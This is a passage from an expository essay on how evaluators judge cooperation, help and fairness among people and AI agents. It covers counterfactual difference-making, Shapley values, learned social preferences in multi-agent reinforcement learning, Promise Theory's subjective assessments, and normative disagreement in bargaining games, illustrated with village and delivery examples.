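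The evaluator must also choose how far ahead to look. Barnett and colleagues leave this choice to whoever uses their measure. Suppose Jonas spends the day digging a drain instead of harvesting. As a result, Iris gets 2 fewer sacks in the first year and 1 extra sack in each later year. If the evaluator counts only the first year or two, Jonas has hindered her. Over three years he has made no difference, and over four or more he has helped her.

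### Sharing the credit

Removing one agent at a time gives odd results when several agents contribute. Suppose clearing a fallen tree from a lane is worth 10 to the village and takes two neighbours. If either had stayed away, the tree would still be there, so each counts as making a difference of 10, and the total is 20, twice what the village gained. If either could have cleared the tree alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as making a difference, although the lane is clear.

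The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both results. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join. When the tree takes two people, whoever joins second adds 10, so each neighbour's share is 5. When one person is enough, whoever joins first adds 10, and each share is again 5. The shares add up to the real gain, but a neighbour gets 5 whether they were indispensable or not needed at all.

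This matters for teams of people and AI agents, which researchers usually score only on whether they complete the task. For example, a person and a program might have to deliver as many bowls of soup as possible in a simulated kitchen. In one session, the program does everything while the person wanders about. In another, each keeps using what the other has chopped or cooked. If both sessions produce eight bowls, they get the same score.

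An evaluator could instead measure how often each partner depends on something the other did. This would distinguish the two sessions but would not show that the partners helped each other. The program might leave onions on the counter for the person to carry when it could have carried them faster itself. The partners would then rely on each other more and deliver less soup. The evaluator needs both measurements and an estimate of what the program would have delivered alone.

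### How people judge helping and hindering

People also care about what the helper meant to do. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, gives the example of a young child who intends to help with the grocery shopping but slows the parent down. To learn how people combine intentions with results, the researchers showed participants step-by-step animations of two agents on a grid. Red tried to reach a star before time ran out. Only Blue could move boxes, and it did so either to clear Red's path or to block it.

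The first experiment had 200 participants in four groups of 50, who watched the same 30 scenes. One group judged what Blue was trying to do. The others judged how likely Red would have been to succeed if Blue hadn't been there, how much effort Blue had made, or how responsible Blue was for Red's success or failure. All participants answered on sliders from 0 to 100.

Wu and colleagues built a model of these judgements in three steps:

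1. It works backwards from Blue's moves to the aim that would best explain them.
2. It removes Blue and simulates Red's attempt many times, with some randomness in Red's choices. The more often the result differs from what really happened, the more difference Blue made.
3. It combines the two results in a weighted sum:

responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × difference

Here "intention" is how strongly Blue seems to have meant the outcome that occurred, and α, β₁ and β₂ are numbers fitted to the participants' answers.

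The researchers used the first groups' average judgements to predict the responsibility ratings. Intention and difference together gave a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Intention alone gave 0.90 and difference alone gave 0.68. Replacing intention with effort lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.74, presumably because saboteurs can also work hard. A rule based only on what was visible on the screen, such as the number of steps each agent took, gave 0.65.

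The scenes show why both parts matter. When Blue meant to help and Red succeeded, participants gave Blue more responsibility if Red could not have succeeded alone. When Red succeeded despite Blue's attempt to hinder, they gave Blue little responsibility.

In the second experiment, with 150 new participants and 24 scenes, the agents also reasoned about each other. Red tried to guess Blue's intentions, which Blue could fake. In one scene, Blue walks up to a box and picks it up, as if to clear the way, then puts it back in the same place. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Because the box ends up where it started, Blue has hindered Red only by changing what Red believed.

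The combined model again did best, with a correlation of 0.92, but the relative weights of its two parts had changed. The fitted weights imply the following responsibility ratings at the ends of the scales.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue fully intended the outcome, which would have happened anyway** | 72 | 43 |
| **Blue intended the opposite, but made all the difference** | 28 | 60 |

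In the simpler scenes, a well-meaning but unnecessary helper would get more credit for a success than a saboteur whose plan backfired, but in the scenes with pretence the helper would get less. So the same kind of evaluator may weigh the same two considerations differently in different scenes.

Individuals also differed. The combined model best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but only 14 in the second. The difference Blue made was enough to describe about 20 of the others, and intention alone described the rest. These people may have been applying different criteria. Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the scenes were harder to interpret. Participants' judgements of intention and of what would have happened were closer to the middle of the scale than in the first experiment, and people who are unsure may rely on whichever consideration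 seems clearer to them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A third experiment focused on the agent receiving the help. Its 100 participants judged a round in which Red failed, and half of them had first watched an earlier round between the same two agents. In some scenes, Blue helped Red succeed in the first round and offered the same help in the second, but Red took another route. In others, Blue blocked Red the same way in both rounds. On average, participants who had seen the earlier round held Red more responsible than those who had not (72.7 against 44.0) and Blue less responsible (49.9 against 59.5).

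To predict the ratings for Red, the researchers changed the baseline by leaving Blue in place and simulating what would have happened if Red had started the round with the beliefs that the evidence supported. The same failure can therefore seem to be Blue's fault or Red's, depending on whether the evaluator imagines the round without Blue or with a Red whose beliefs matched the evidence. Wu and colleagues connect this to victim blaming, which often begins when people think about what the victim could have done differently.

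The participants rated responsibility, which is not quite the same as whether Blue "helped". The researchers also chose the baseline for them by asking what would have happened without Blue. The good fit shows that people's answers to that question predict their judgements, but not that people would have chosen the same baseline unprompted. They might have imagined a typical person, a reasonable person or themselves in Blue's place. Wu and colleagues call the choice of comparison a key open question and note that expectations about how someone should act influence it. A villager who expects a full day's work from any neighbour may well judge Jonas more harshly than one who expects nothing.

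### Valuing an outcome from someone else's position

So far, the example has assumed that anyone can look up that each sack is worth 1 to Iris. Such values are often available in research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers let agents read one another's rewards to make them care about each other. This is rarely possible outside a simulation. Manufacturers of driverless cars, for example, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to other companies' cars.

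People commonly get around this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, gave learning agents a simple version of this ability. Each agent sees what the others observe and do during training, but only its own rewards. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next.
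2. It applies the same predictor to another agent's experience. If *f*ᵢ is agent *i*'s predictor, its estimate of agent *j*'s reward is *f*ᵢ(what *j* observed, what *j* did, what *j* observed next).
3. It adds up these estimates over time, giving older ones less weight. If the weight falls by a tenth each step, an agent that ate one apple two steps ago and another just now has a total of 0.9² + 1 = 1.81.
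4. In some versions it also looks ahead, adding the future reward that it would expect in the other agent's position.
5. It uses the result to decide how much to care. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average rises, while an inequity-averse agent loses when it is behind the others or ahead of them.

The researchers tried adding this concern to the agent's own reward. They also tried leaving the reward alone and using the estimates to adjust how strongly the agent reinforced each action.

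In Escape Room, one of the three test games, five agents are locked in. If at least three pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, every agent standing at the door gains 10. The best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents at the lever and two at the door. Agents that care only about their own reward never learn to pull the lever, and earn nothing. But an agent that has been through the door can recognise what going through it is worth to another agent. The best versions of the method reached 17, as did agents that could read the others' rewards.

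In the game Clean Up, apples grow only while somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Benevolent agents that could read one another's true rewards harvested the most, about 1,530 apples among five agents. But the two that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing for the whole run. Inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards harvested about 12% less, but each got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. An evaluator who counts total apples will prefer the first group, while one who looks at the worst-off agent will prefer the second.

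Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards also harvested more than those with true rewards, and their poorest member received more than twice as much as the other group's poorest. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were misleading. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents that saw true rewards stopped eating altogether. However, the better group also had the look-ahead in step 4, which the other group lacked. Its advantage may have come more from counting the cleaner's prospects than from estimating the rewards.

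The method did less well in Commons Harvest, in which seven agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. Agents using the best version harvested twice as much as agents with no concern for others, but agents that could read true rewards harvested even more. The game lets agents fire a beam that lowers its target's reward by 50, while an apple adds only 1. This large penalty dominated what the reward predictors learned and made them worse at recognising ordinary gains.

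### When values or views differ

All of these agents valued an apple equally. To test what happens when agents value apples differently, the researchers made an apple worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. The method can then no longer recover another agent's reward. For example, if a high-value agent and an ordinary one eat 100 apples each, the apples are worth 200 to the first and 100 to the second.

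| | Ordinary agent's total | High-value agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| **By each agent's own reward** | 100 | 200 |
| **As the ordinary agent estimates them** | 100 | 100 |
| **As the high-value agent estimates them** | 200 | 200 |

Both agents conclude that they are equally well off. They agree with each other, and by the true rewards they are both wrong.

The agents that estimated rewards still cooperated despite this error. Their total return was similar to that of the agents that read the true rewards, and they divided it more evenly. But high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the reward. The same happened when agents could read the true rewards, so the wrong estimates were not the only reason no agent adjusted for the difference in values.

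Restricting each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window around itself did more damage, and cooperation collapsed among the inequity-averse agents that had done well before. They still estimated the others' current rewards accurately, but the look-ahead had to estimate another agent's prospects from a patch of map that the evaluator might never have seen from that position. As a result, the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents with true rewards also made cooperation collapse. Benevolent agents that used the estimates only to adjust their learning kept cooperating.

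The test of differing values was mild because every agent still liked apples. Mohamed and colleagues note that an agent needs more than a model of its own reward when different events reward different agents. If Iris loves milk and Jonas can't digest it, she will think she is helping him by leaving milk at his door each morning, and she won't learn otherwise by watching him drink it out of politeness.

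Small errors of this kind can also add up between people who mean to be fair. Suppose Iris and Jonas each try to repay every favour in full, but an hour of work feels 1.25 times as large to them when they give it as when they receive it. Jonas gives Iris 10 hours. She returns 8, which feel to her like 10. He returns 6.4, she returns 5.12, and after several more rounds they hardly help each other. Each sincerely believes they have repaid everything they received, but sees the other giving less each time.

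### Whether a partner is worth having

The value of a partner also depends on each agent's goals. Sharing a journey makes sense with a friend going to the same place, but not with one travelling in the opposite direction. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) use this example to criticise research on teamwork between strangers, which usually assumes that working together is always best.

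They divide goals into those an agent can reach alone and those that need a partner. A goal is worthwhile for an agent if it would bring that agent a reward and is also achievable, either alone or because a partner wants it too. In symbols, the worthwhile goals are

*G*(own) ∩ (*G*(partner) ∪ *G*(solo))

where *G*(own) and *G*(partner) are the goals that reward each of them and *G*(solo) is the set of goals that need no partner. Suppose an agent wants apples and plums, its partner wants plums and oranges, and all the fruit takes two to pick except a few small apples. The plums and the small apples are worthwhile. The large apples are not, because the partner has no reason to help with them.

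In one of the test environments, two agents move around a grid. Each corner gives a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the agent, and only if both agents go there. The centre gives 0.2 and requires only one agent. If a corner rewards both agents, an agent can earn 1 there with its partner instead of 0.2 alone, so the partner is worth 0.8 to it. If no corner rewards both, the partner is worth nothing, and an agent that heads for its preferred corner anyway will wait there alone.

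The researchers' learning method, GRILL, separates how to reach a goal from which goal to choose. The way to pick an apple is the same for everyone, so the agent first learns it by imitating recorded behaviour. It then learns by trial and error which goals to pursue, since the choice depends on its own goals and its partner's. Over 20 training runs, GRILL earned more on average than three other methods in both the grid and a harder fruit-gathering game. In the fruit game it chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, but it passed up achievable shared goals slightly more often than the other methods did.

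Knowing what the partner wants made a large difference. Each agent displayed a signal of its goals, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied how noisy that signal was. A version of GRILL that also learned to predict its partner's actions earned 5.5% more than the basic version when the signal was clear, 95.2% more when it was very noisy, and 142.6% more when it was removed. So an agent can learn about a partner's goals by watching what the partner does, and this is most useful when it has little other information about them.

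All these scores measure success by the learning agent's own reward. Taylor-Davies and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent pursues a goal that brings it no reward, which would include going to a corner purely for the partner's sake. Suppose the two agents have no corner in common, and each could get 0.2 by pursuing goals it can reach alone. If the learner joins its partner at the partner's favourite corner, the learner loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8. This is a donation game with *c* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8. An evaluator that counts both agents equally would call the trip generous, but the researchers' scoring would count it as a failure.

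## Promise Theory: every agent makes its own assessment

An agent is easier to evaluate if it said beforehand what it would do. If Jonas promised Iris a full day's work and left at noon, she can compare what he did with what he promised, and nobody has to guess what a selfish neighbour would have done in his place. But people can still disagree about whether he kept the promise.

Promise Theory is a formal account of how agents make promises and judge them. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) dates it to 2004 and presents it as an alternative to treating machines as devices that obey a central controller. The theory grew out of Burgess's work on CFEngine, a program that runs on each computer in a data centre and manages that computer's settings.

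### Offers, acceptances and impositions

An agent in this theory can be a person, a program or a cell, as long as outsiders can't fully determine what it does. A promise is an intention an agent has made known to others. The basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." Jonas can promise to come to Iris's field, but he can't promise that Paul will lend him a cart. He can promise to come if Paul lends it, though Burgess considers such a promise incomplete until Jonas also tells Iris he will accept the cart.

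The same rule covers receiving. A supplier of animal feed can promise to deliver, but only the client can promise to take the delivery. Burgess writes the offer as +*b* and the acceptance as −*b*, where *b* describes what the agent offers or accepts. Suppose the two promises are:

- supplier to client: +{Monday, Wednesday, Friday}
- client to supplier: −{Wednesday, Thursday, Friday}

Deliveries can succeed only on the days in the overlap, {Wednesday, Friday}, and fewer will succeed if either side fails to keep its promise. If the van comes on Monday and the gate is locked, the supplier has done what it offered, but the client has received nothing.

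Burgess calls it voluntary cooperation when one agent freely offers something and another freely accepts it. He contrasts this with an imposition, an attempt to make another agent accept something without its agreement, like throwing someone a ball without arranging it first. He thinks impositions generally work badly because the receiver may not notice them and may have no reason to comply.

*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) gives a related reason for preferring promises to obligations. Obligations come from many sources, such as laws and other people's expectations. They can conflict, and the agent bound by them can't resolve the conflict alone. An agent's promises all come from the agent itself, so it can check that they are consistent.

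This leaves out much of what people dispute about cooperation. Marta complains that Jonas withheld a day's help from Iris, but he had never promised it. She thinks neighbours owe each other help, and Burgess classes such perceived obligations as tacit impositions. Marta could reply that anyone who lives in the village has promised to follow its customs. Evaluators could then also disagree about whether a custom counts as a promise.

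### One delivery record, three assessments

Bergstra and Burgess define an assessment as "a subjective statement made by an agent" about whether its own or another agent's intentions were fulfilled. A promise is kept relative to an observer if that observer assesses that the outcome complies with it. The promiser, the recipient and any third party who knows of the promise can each make their own assessment.

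Suppose the supplier promises on-time deliveries without naming a success rate. The first eight of its ten deliveries are on time, and the last two are late. Two clients see all ten, and an onlooker sees only the last five.

| | On time | Share | Required share | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First client** | 8 of 10 | 80% | 75% | Kept |
| **Second client** | 8 of 10 | 80% | 90% | Not kept |
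| **Onlooker** | 3 of 5 | 60% | 75% | Not kept |

The second client and the onlooker reach the same verdict for different reasons. The onlooker shares the first client's criterion and would agree with that client if it saw the full record. The second client has already seen the full record and still disagrees with the first client.

Bergstra and Burgess would not call the supplier's promise broken, because they reserve that word for a promise that, from any reasonable perspective, has not been kept and never will be. They would not call it kept in absolute terms either, because that requires everyone who knows of the promise to assess it as kept. In their view, the disagreement casts no doubt on the promise itself.

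The later work adds ways to quantify assessments. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) lets an agent sort outcomes into more categories than "kept" and "not kept", such as early, on time, late and missing. Burgess stresses that each agent assesses outcomes on its own terms, with its own information and by its own clock. Differences in clocks could matter when people work with software. A program waiting for a person to approve its next step may classify the reply as missing within seconds and go elsewhere, while the person thinks the reply is well on time.

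Agents also differ in how they remember. Burgess describes a rule suited to simple agents, which need to store only one number:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest result

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the agent forgets. Suppose a third client uses λ = 0.8, counts an on-time delivery as 1 and a late one as 0, and starts with an estimate of 1. Its estimate stays at 1 for the first eight deliveries, then falls to 0.8 and 0.64 after the two late ones. If the late deliveries had come first, the estimate would have fallen to 0.64 and then climbed back to 0.94. A client that requires an estimate of 0.75 would find the promise kept only if the late deliveries came first, although eight of ten deliveries were on time in both cases.

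Burgess also calculates the probability of an assessment, which is the probability that the receiver will classify the outcome in a certain way, given that the supplier made its offer and the receiver accepted it. This can differ from the probability that the van will be on time, because it also depends on the receiver's threshold. Burgess says that any such threshold is ultimately arbitrary unless the situation itself separates the outcomes clearly.

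### How the same promise comes to look different

The clients at least agreed on what "on time" meant, but Burgess argues in his April paper that independent agents should expect some misunderstanding, because each has its own language and they can communicate only through what their languages have in common.

He gives an example with two sets of commands. One agent uses SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK, and the other uses PUT, GET and APPEND. PUT corresponds to SEND, GET to RECEIVE, and APPEND to SEEK, FORWARD and SEND together. Every command in the second set can be translated into the first, but BACK has no equivalent in the second. If the first agent promises to move back, the second can't record the promise and so can't assess it.

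A larger vocabulary lets agents explain themselves, but it also gives them more ways to misread each other. Burgess warns that even agents running the same language model need not understand one another, because each chooses its words in its own context. Suppose one copy orders feed for a farm that closes at five, and another takes orders for a supplier whose vans run until midnight. They agree on delivery "by the end of Tuesday", and the van arrives at eight that evening. The supplier's copy records the promise as kept, but the farm's copy doesn't. Burgess argues this point but doesn't test it experimentally, so he leaves open how often such misunderstandings happen.

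Agents can also watch the same thing and see different parts of it. Suppose the supplier promises to keep its store cold, but a faulty cooler alternates all day between an hour on and an hour off. Two inspectors each visit every two hours, the second an hour after the first. The first always finds the cooler running, and the second never does. Someone who checked every half-hour would see what was wrong.

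The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a result from information theory, shows that an observer must sample a signal at more than twice its highest frequency to reconstruct it completely. Burgess concludes that agents of similar ability must sometimes miss or misread each other's signals, since they can't all sample twice as fast as one another. This holds if they act as fast as they can observe. If each acted at less than half the speed at which it can observe, they could in principle all keep up. Burgess suggests limiting the speed of artificial agents, though mainly to stop them from outpacing what people intend.

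Intermediaries add another source of disagreement. Suppose the supplier tells a courier that the feed will arrive on Tuesday if the road is open, but the courier tells the client only that it will arrive on Tuesday. If the road floods, the client will think the promise was broken, while the supplier will think it never promised to deliver through a flood. Burgess notes that the intermediary becomes the chief suspect in such cases, although it may have changed the message unintentionally.

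One remedy is for everyone in the chain to promise their part directly to everyone else. A chain with one intermediary has three agents and three pairs of agents. With three intermediaries there are ten pairs, and with ten there are 66. The number of promises grows roughly with the square of the number of intermediaries. Burgess observes that people often choose to trust the chain because checking it takes too much effort.

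### Bringing assessments closer together

Burgess does not expect independent agents to be alike unless they calibrate themselves to a common source, which he describes as a leader. The leader can be a person, a rule, a signal or a trail, as long as the other agents choose to follow it. By following it, they give up some of their independence.

Suppose both clients and the onlooker adopt a trade association's standard of 80%. The clients now agree that the supplier kept its promise, but the onlooker still counts 60% and disagrees. The onlooker also needs the half of the delivery record it is missing, because a common threshold is enough for agreement only when evaluators have the same information.

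Agents can also agree on a standard in advance. Burgess describes a contract as a collection of promises by all the parties, which each party approves by signing. These promises can specify a tolerance. In an example from Bergstra and Burgess, a manufacturer sells electronic resistors with a promised resistance of 500 ohms to within 5%. Anything from 475 to 525 ohms keeps that promise, so a buyer who wanted 1% can be disappointed but has little ground for saying that the manufacturer let them down. The second client would be in the same position if the supplier had promised that at least 75% of its deliveries would be on time. Bergstra and Burgess add that an assessor can also promise to apply certain criteria.

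Without a contract, agents may have to talk until they agree on what they mean. If the receiver restates the message in its own words, the sender can check whether it was understood. This is more useful than repeating the same words, which doesn't help a receiver who misunderstood them. If the farm's copy of the language model had replied "so the van will be here before we close at five", the other copy could have corrected it. But Burgess points out that longer explanations can introduce contradictions, and that agents can't tell on their own when they have said enough.

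Trust, in his account, tells an agent how often to check. A client forms a view of how reliable a supplier is from past dealings and from what others report, and watches less reliable suppliers more closely. Burgess expresses this as

*v* = √(2(*V*ᵣ − *V*ₛ − risk) / ρ)

where *v* is the rate of checking, *V*ₛ is the client's assessment of the supplier's effort to deliver, *V*ᵣ is its assessment of its own effort to receive, and ρ sets the scale. The client checks less often if it is willing to accept some risk, and not at all if the supplier's effort seems at least equal to its own. If the client accepts no risk, a gap four times as large makes it check twice as often. Burgess derives the formula by treating trust like energy in physics, so its exact form needs support from observations of how agents really check on each other.

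Checking less saves effort, but it can also keep agents' assessments from converging. Suppose a trusting client checks only two of the ten deliveries, chosen at random. The chance that both were on time is 8/10 × 7/9, or about 62%. So this client will probably believe that the supplier has a perfect record, while a suspicious client who checks all ten will count two failures. Burgess adds that machines may have no natural limit on how much they watch each other, although a battery-powered vehicle will have less energy for this than a program in a data centre.

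Agents don't need to settle every disagreement. In another of Bergstra and Burgess's examples, one agent pays another 400 dollars a year to wash windows, and an observer thinks this is a poor deal. The arrangement is stable anyway, because the two agents who have to keep it going are both happy with it.

### Does responsibility lie with the receiver?

The most contentious part of the theory is Burgess's Downstream Principle, which holds that agents receiving a promise have the final say over the outcome, since they can reject whatever arrives or use it in their own way. Burgess also holds the receiver responsible when a promise fails, because a client whose supplier lets it down could have found a second supplier or planned for the failure. He sees no use in blaming a newspaper for bad news or a chatbot for a bad answer.

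This is often good practical advice. If two suppliers are each late 20% of the time, and their delays are independent, both will be late only 4% of the time. A client that orders from both will get at least one delivery on time in 96% of cases. But the client has to pay for both orders, and a flooded road could delay them together.

The principle is much weaker as a general claim about responsibility. A client can refuse feed but can't make it arrive, so the power to refuse falls short of control over the outcome, especially for someone who has only one supplier. Burgess answers that an agent with no alternative has in effect promised away its own independence. This fits a farm that signed an exclusive contract to get a discount, but not a patient who lives near the only pharmacy in the district and never made such a promise.

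Burgess's other answer is better. He separates causal responsibility, which concerns the receiver's freedom to go elsewhere, from moral responsibility, which he treats as a human judgement about good or bad intent that lies outside the formal theory. On this reading, the principle identifies who could have arranged things differently and leaves open who was at fault. But Burgess also writes that the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", and this doesn't follow. The failure seems to be the client's doing if the evaluator imagines the client ordering elsewhere, and the supplier's if it imagines the van leaving on time. Wu and colleagues found that people's judgements shifted in a similar way when they had reason to think about what the agent being helped could have done. The Downstream Principle fixes one of these imagined alternatives as the baseline for every case.

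### Assessments without good reasons

In Promise Theory, a client's judgement that a supplier failed is an assessment like any other, even if it is based on dislike of the van's colour. Bergstra and Burgess acknowledge that an assessment "might or might not be rationally obtained", and they regard this as a fair model of the world, not a weakness.

They are right if the aim is to explain what agents do next. The client will take its business elsewhere because of the verdict it reached, even if it could have reached a better one. But that verdict doesn't settle whether the supplier deserved to lose the business. Viktor's defence of Jonas was a mistake by Viktor's own criterion, because he forgot that Iris had been in hospital, and a theory that only records verdicts cannot identify that mistake.

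An assessor's promise to apply certain criteria could fill part of this gap. If the client promises to judge suppliers only by punctuality, others can point out that judging them by the colour of the van breaks that promise. Their view is also an assessment, so somebody could dispute it. The dispute will probably be short if the criterion is easy to check, as with a time stamp on a delivery note, and may last much longer if the criterion is something like "reasonable effort".

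### What the theory can predict

Promise Theory gives many reasons why agents might disagree, but it doesn't predict how much they will. Calculating that requires knowing how each agent makes its assessments. Suppose a supplier promises to deliver on time and has an 80% chance of doing so for each delivery, independently of the others. A client that requires 75% of ten deliveries to be on time needs at least eight, and has about a 68% chance of judging the promise kept. A client that requires 90% needs at least nine, which lowers the chance to about 38%. The two clients will disagree whenever exactly eight deliveries are on time, which happens about 30% of the time.

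The result of this calculation depends mostly on the thresholds, which have to come from outside the theory. In his June paper, Burgess calls the need to know each agent's way of assessing "a major obstacle to modelling". A researcher cannot substitute an all-seeing observer's verdict, because the agents act on their own assessments.

The theory has some empirical support, though not for its account of disagreement. Burgess cites CFEngine, which data centres around the world have used, as proof that independent agents can work on a massive scale, but he is describing his own system. CFEngine also succeeds partly because it leaves agents little room to disagree about what a promise meant. Its policy language describes a desired state for the computer, the program moves the computer to that state, and running it again changes nothing.

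Burgess also compares the theory with data on groups formed by about 200,000 agents on Wikipedia, from work with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. His model makes the likelihood of a group of size *N* proportional to

√ν × *e*^(−ν), where ν = 2β(*N* − 1) / *M*

Here *M* is the group size at which contention is greatest, and β reflects how reliably agents keep their promises. The square root represents members' effort to work together, which makes groups grow, and the exponential represents the contention that drives members away. Burgess takes *M* from the data, so the comparison mainly tests the shape of the curve. It concerns group size, not whether members agree about who kept a promise.

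A more direct test would give several evaluators the same delivery record and vary how much of it they saw, how quickly they forgot it and what success rate they required. Researchers could then measure how much each factor changed the verdicts. If the evaluators were people, or language models that weren't told what rate to require, researchers could also measure how much their own thresholds differed.

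## When agents hold different standards of fairness

The clients who disagreed about late deliveries had already agreed to buy from the supplier, but agents can also disagree about the terms on which to cooperate. Each may sincerely offer a deal that would leave both better off, think the other's deal is unfair, and conclude that the other is refusing to cooperate.

Suppose Iris and Jonas want to share a threshing machine, whose owner can visit on either Monday or Thursday. The job needs both of them, and each has to choose a day to keep free without knowing the other's choice. Iris prefers Monday and Jonas prefers Thursday. Iris's payoff is listed first.

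| | Jonas: Monday | Jonas: Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| **Iris: Monday** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Iris: Thursday** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting on Monday and meeting on Thursday are both Nash equilibria, because neither agent can gain by switching days alone, and both are Pareto-optimal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. The payoffs in the table come from the paper's asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

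Nobody in this game is tempted to cheat, because a player who fails to meet the other gets nothing. If Iris waits on Monday and Jonas on Thursday, neither has taken advantage of the other, but each can complain that the other turned down a good offer. Stastny and colleagues observe that research on learning agents had mostly used games with a single cooperative outcome that every agent could accept, and this complaint can't arise in such games.

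### Choosing between good outcomes

Iris and Jonas could settle the matter with a welfare function. They could also toss a coin that both can see and go on the day determined by the result.

| | Monday | Thursday | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iris's expected payoff** | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **Jonas's expected payoff** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Sum** | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| **Minimum** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Product** | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

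The sum (utilitarian welfare) is highest on Monday, and the minimum (egalitarian welfare) is highest on Thursday. The product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is highest with the coin. To see why the coin should be fair, suppose it picks Monday with probability *p*. Iris then expects 2 + 2*p* and Jonas expects 2 − *p*, and the product is

(2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*²

which is largest when *p* is one half.

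Stastny and colleagues use "normative disagreement" to mean disagreement over which principle should decide among mutually beneficial outcomes. If Iris wants to maximize the sum of the payoffs and Jonas wants to maximize the smallest payoff, they can agree about every number in the table and still fail to coordinate on an outcome.

No welfare function is simply the best, because each has some awkward property. The sum, the minimum and weighted coalition payoffs all depend on the units of the payoffs. If Jonas's payoffs are doubled, Monday is worth 4 and 2, Thursday is worth 2 and 4, and the coin gives each of them 3. The sum is now 6 in every case and the minimum is highest with the coin, so the two principles no longer conflict.

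The product recommends the coin in either set of units. So does the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could get. Iris could get at most 4 and Jonas at most 2, and the coin gives each of them three quarters of that. But this rule's recommendation can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the owner could also come on Sunday, which would be worth 6 to Iris and nothing to Jonas. Iris could now get as much as 6, so the rule requires that she get three times as much as Jonas. They would have to use a weighted coin that picks Monday 80% of the time and Thursday otherwise, which gives her 3.6 and him 1.2. Jonas gets less than the 1.5 he had before Sunday was an option, even though they will never meet on Sunday.

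Another drawback of the sum, which the product shares, is that an improvement can leave somebody worse off. If Monday were worth only 2.5 to Iris, the sum would be higher on Thursday, and Jonas would get 2. When better weather raises her Monday payoff to 4, the sum becomes higher on Monday, and Jonas drops to 1. He has some reason to object, and Iris has some reason to reply that the village as a whole is producing more.

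### Terms that are hard to defend

Some demands deserve less respect than others. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game with two equilibria, where the first gives the players 15 and 10 and the second gives them 1 and 11. Both are Pareto-optimal, since the second player does slightly better in the second equilibrium. But they call the second equilibrium unreasonable because no impartial welfare function would select it.

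A welfare function is impartial if it makes no difference which player gets which payoff. An impartial evaluator must rank payoffs of 1 and 11 as high as payoffs of 11 and 1. Both players prefer 15 and 10 to 11 and 1, so an impartial evaluator who accepts that an outcome is better when both players gain must prefer 15 and 10 to either.

The same test rules out neither day in the threshing game. Swapping the Monday payoffs gives Iris 1 and Jonas 4, which is worse for Iris than Thursday's 2 and 2 but better for Jonas. Two impartial evaluators can therefore still disagree.

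The test also relies on a unit of payoff meaning the same for both players. But a weighted sum favours payoffs of 1 and 11 only if each unit of the second player's payoff counts more than 14 times as much as a unit of the first player's, which would be hard to believe in most real disputes.

Players have much less to disagree about in symmetric games. In the usual version of Bach or Stravinsky, the equilibria have payoffs of 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, so a shared coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average without lowering the total. Stastny and colleagues concentrate on asymmetric games for this reason.

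### Punishing someone for complying

If the machine comes every week, Iris and Jonas can respond to what happened before. Stastny and colleagues define a norm for repeated situations like this one by three parts:

- the policies that comply with the norm, where a policy is a plan for what to do after any history of events;
- a rule for judging whether somebody has deviated;
- the policies for punishing a deviation.

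Suppose Iris's norm is that both choose Monday, and that if either doesn't, the other keeps choosing Monday. Jonas has the same norm with Thursday in place of Monday. In the first week, Iris waits on Monday and Jonas on Thursday. Each has complied with their own norm and judges that the other has deviated, so each punishes the other by choosing the same day again. They miss each other every week, and each judges every time that the other is at fault.

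Neither can learn much by watching the other. When Iris chooses Monday, she may be complying, punishing Jonas or being stubborn, and he can't tell which. Monday is also the harshest day she could stick to as punishment, since it leaves Jonas with at most 1, while Thursday would let him have 2.

Harsher norms make this worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a class of repeated games, there are policies that each maximise a different welfare function and do disastrously against each other. Each policy follows the plan that is best by its own welfare function until the other player departs from it, then keeps that player's payoff as low as possible forever. If both agents follow the same plan, the threat of punishment helps to keep the plan stable and is never carried out, but if their plans differ, both soon carry out their threats.

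### Programs trained apart

Stastny and colleagues looked for the same failure in learning programs. They worried that two companies might separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy the systems without agreeing on what counts as fair. They used two methods that other researchers had designed to produce cooperation.

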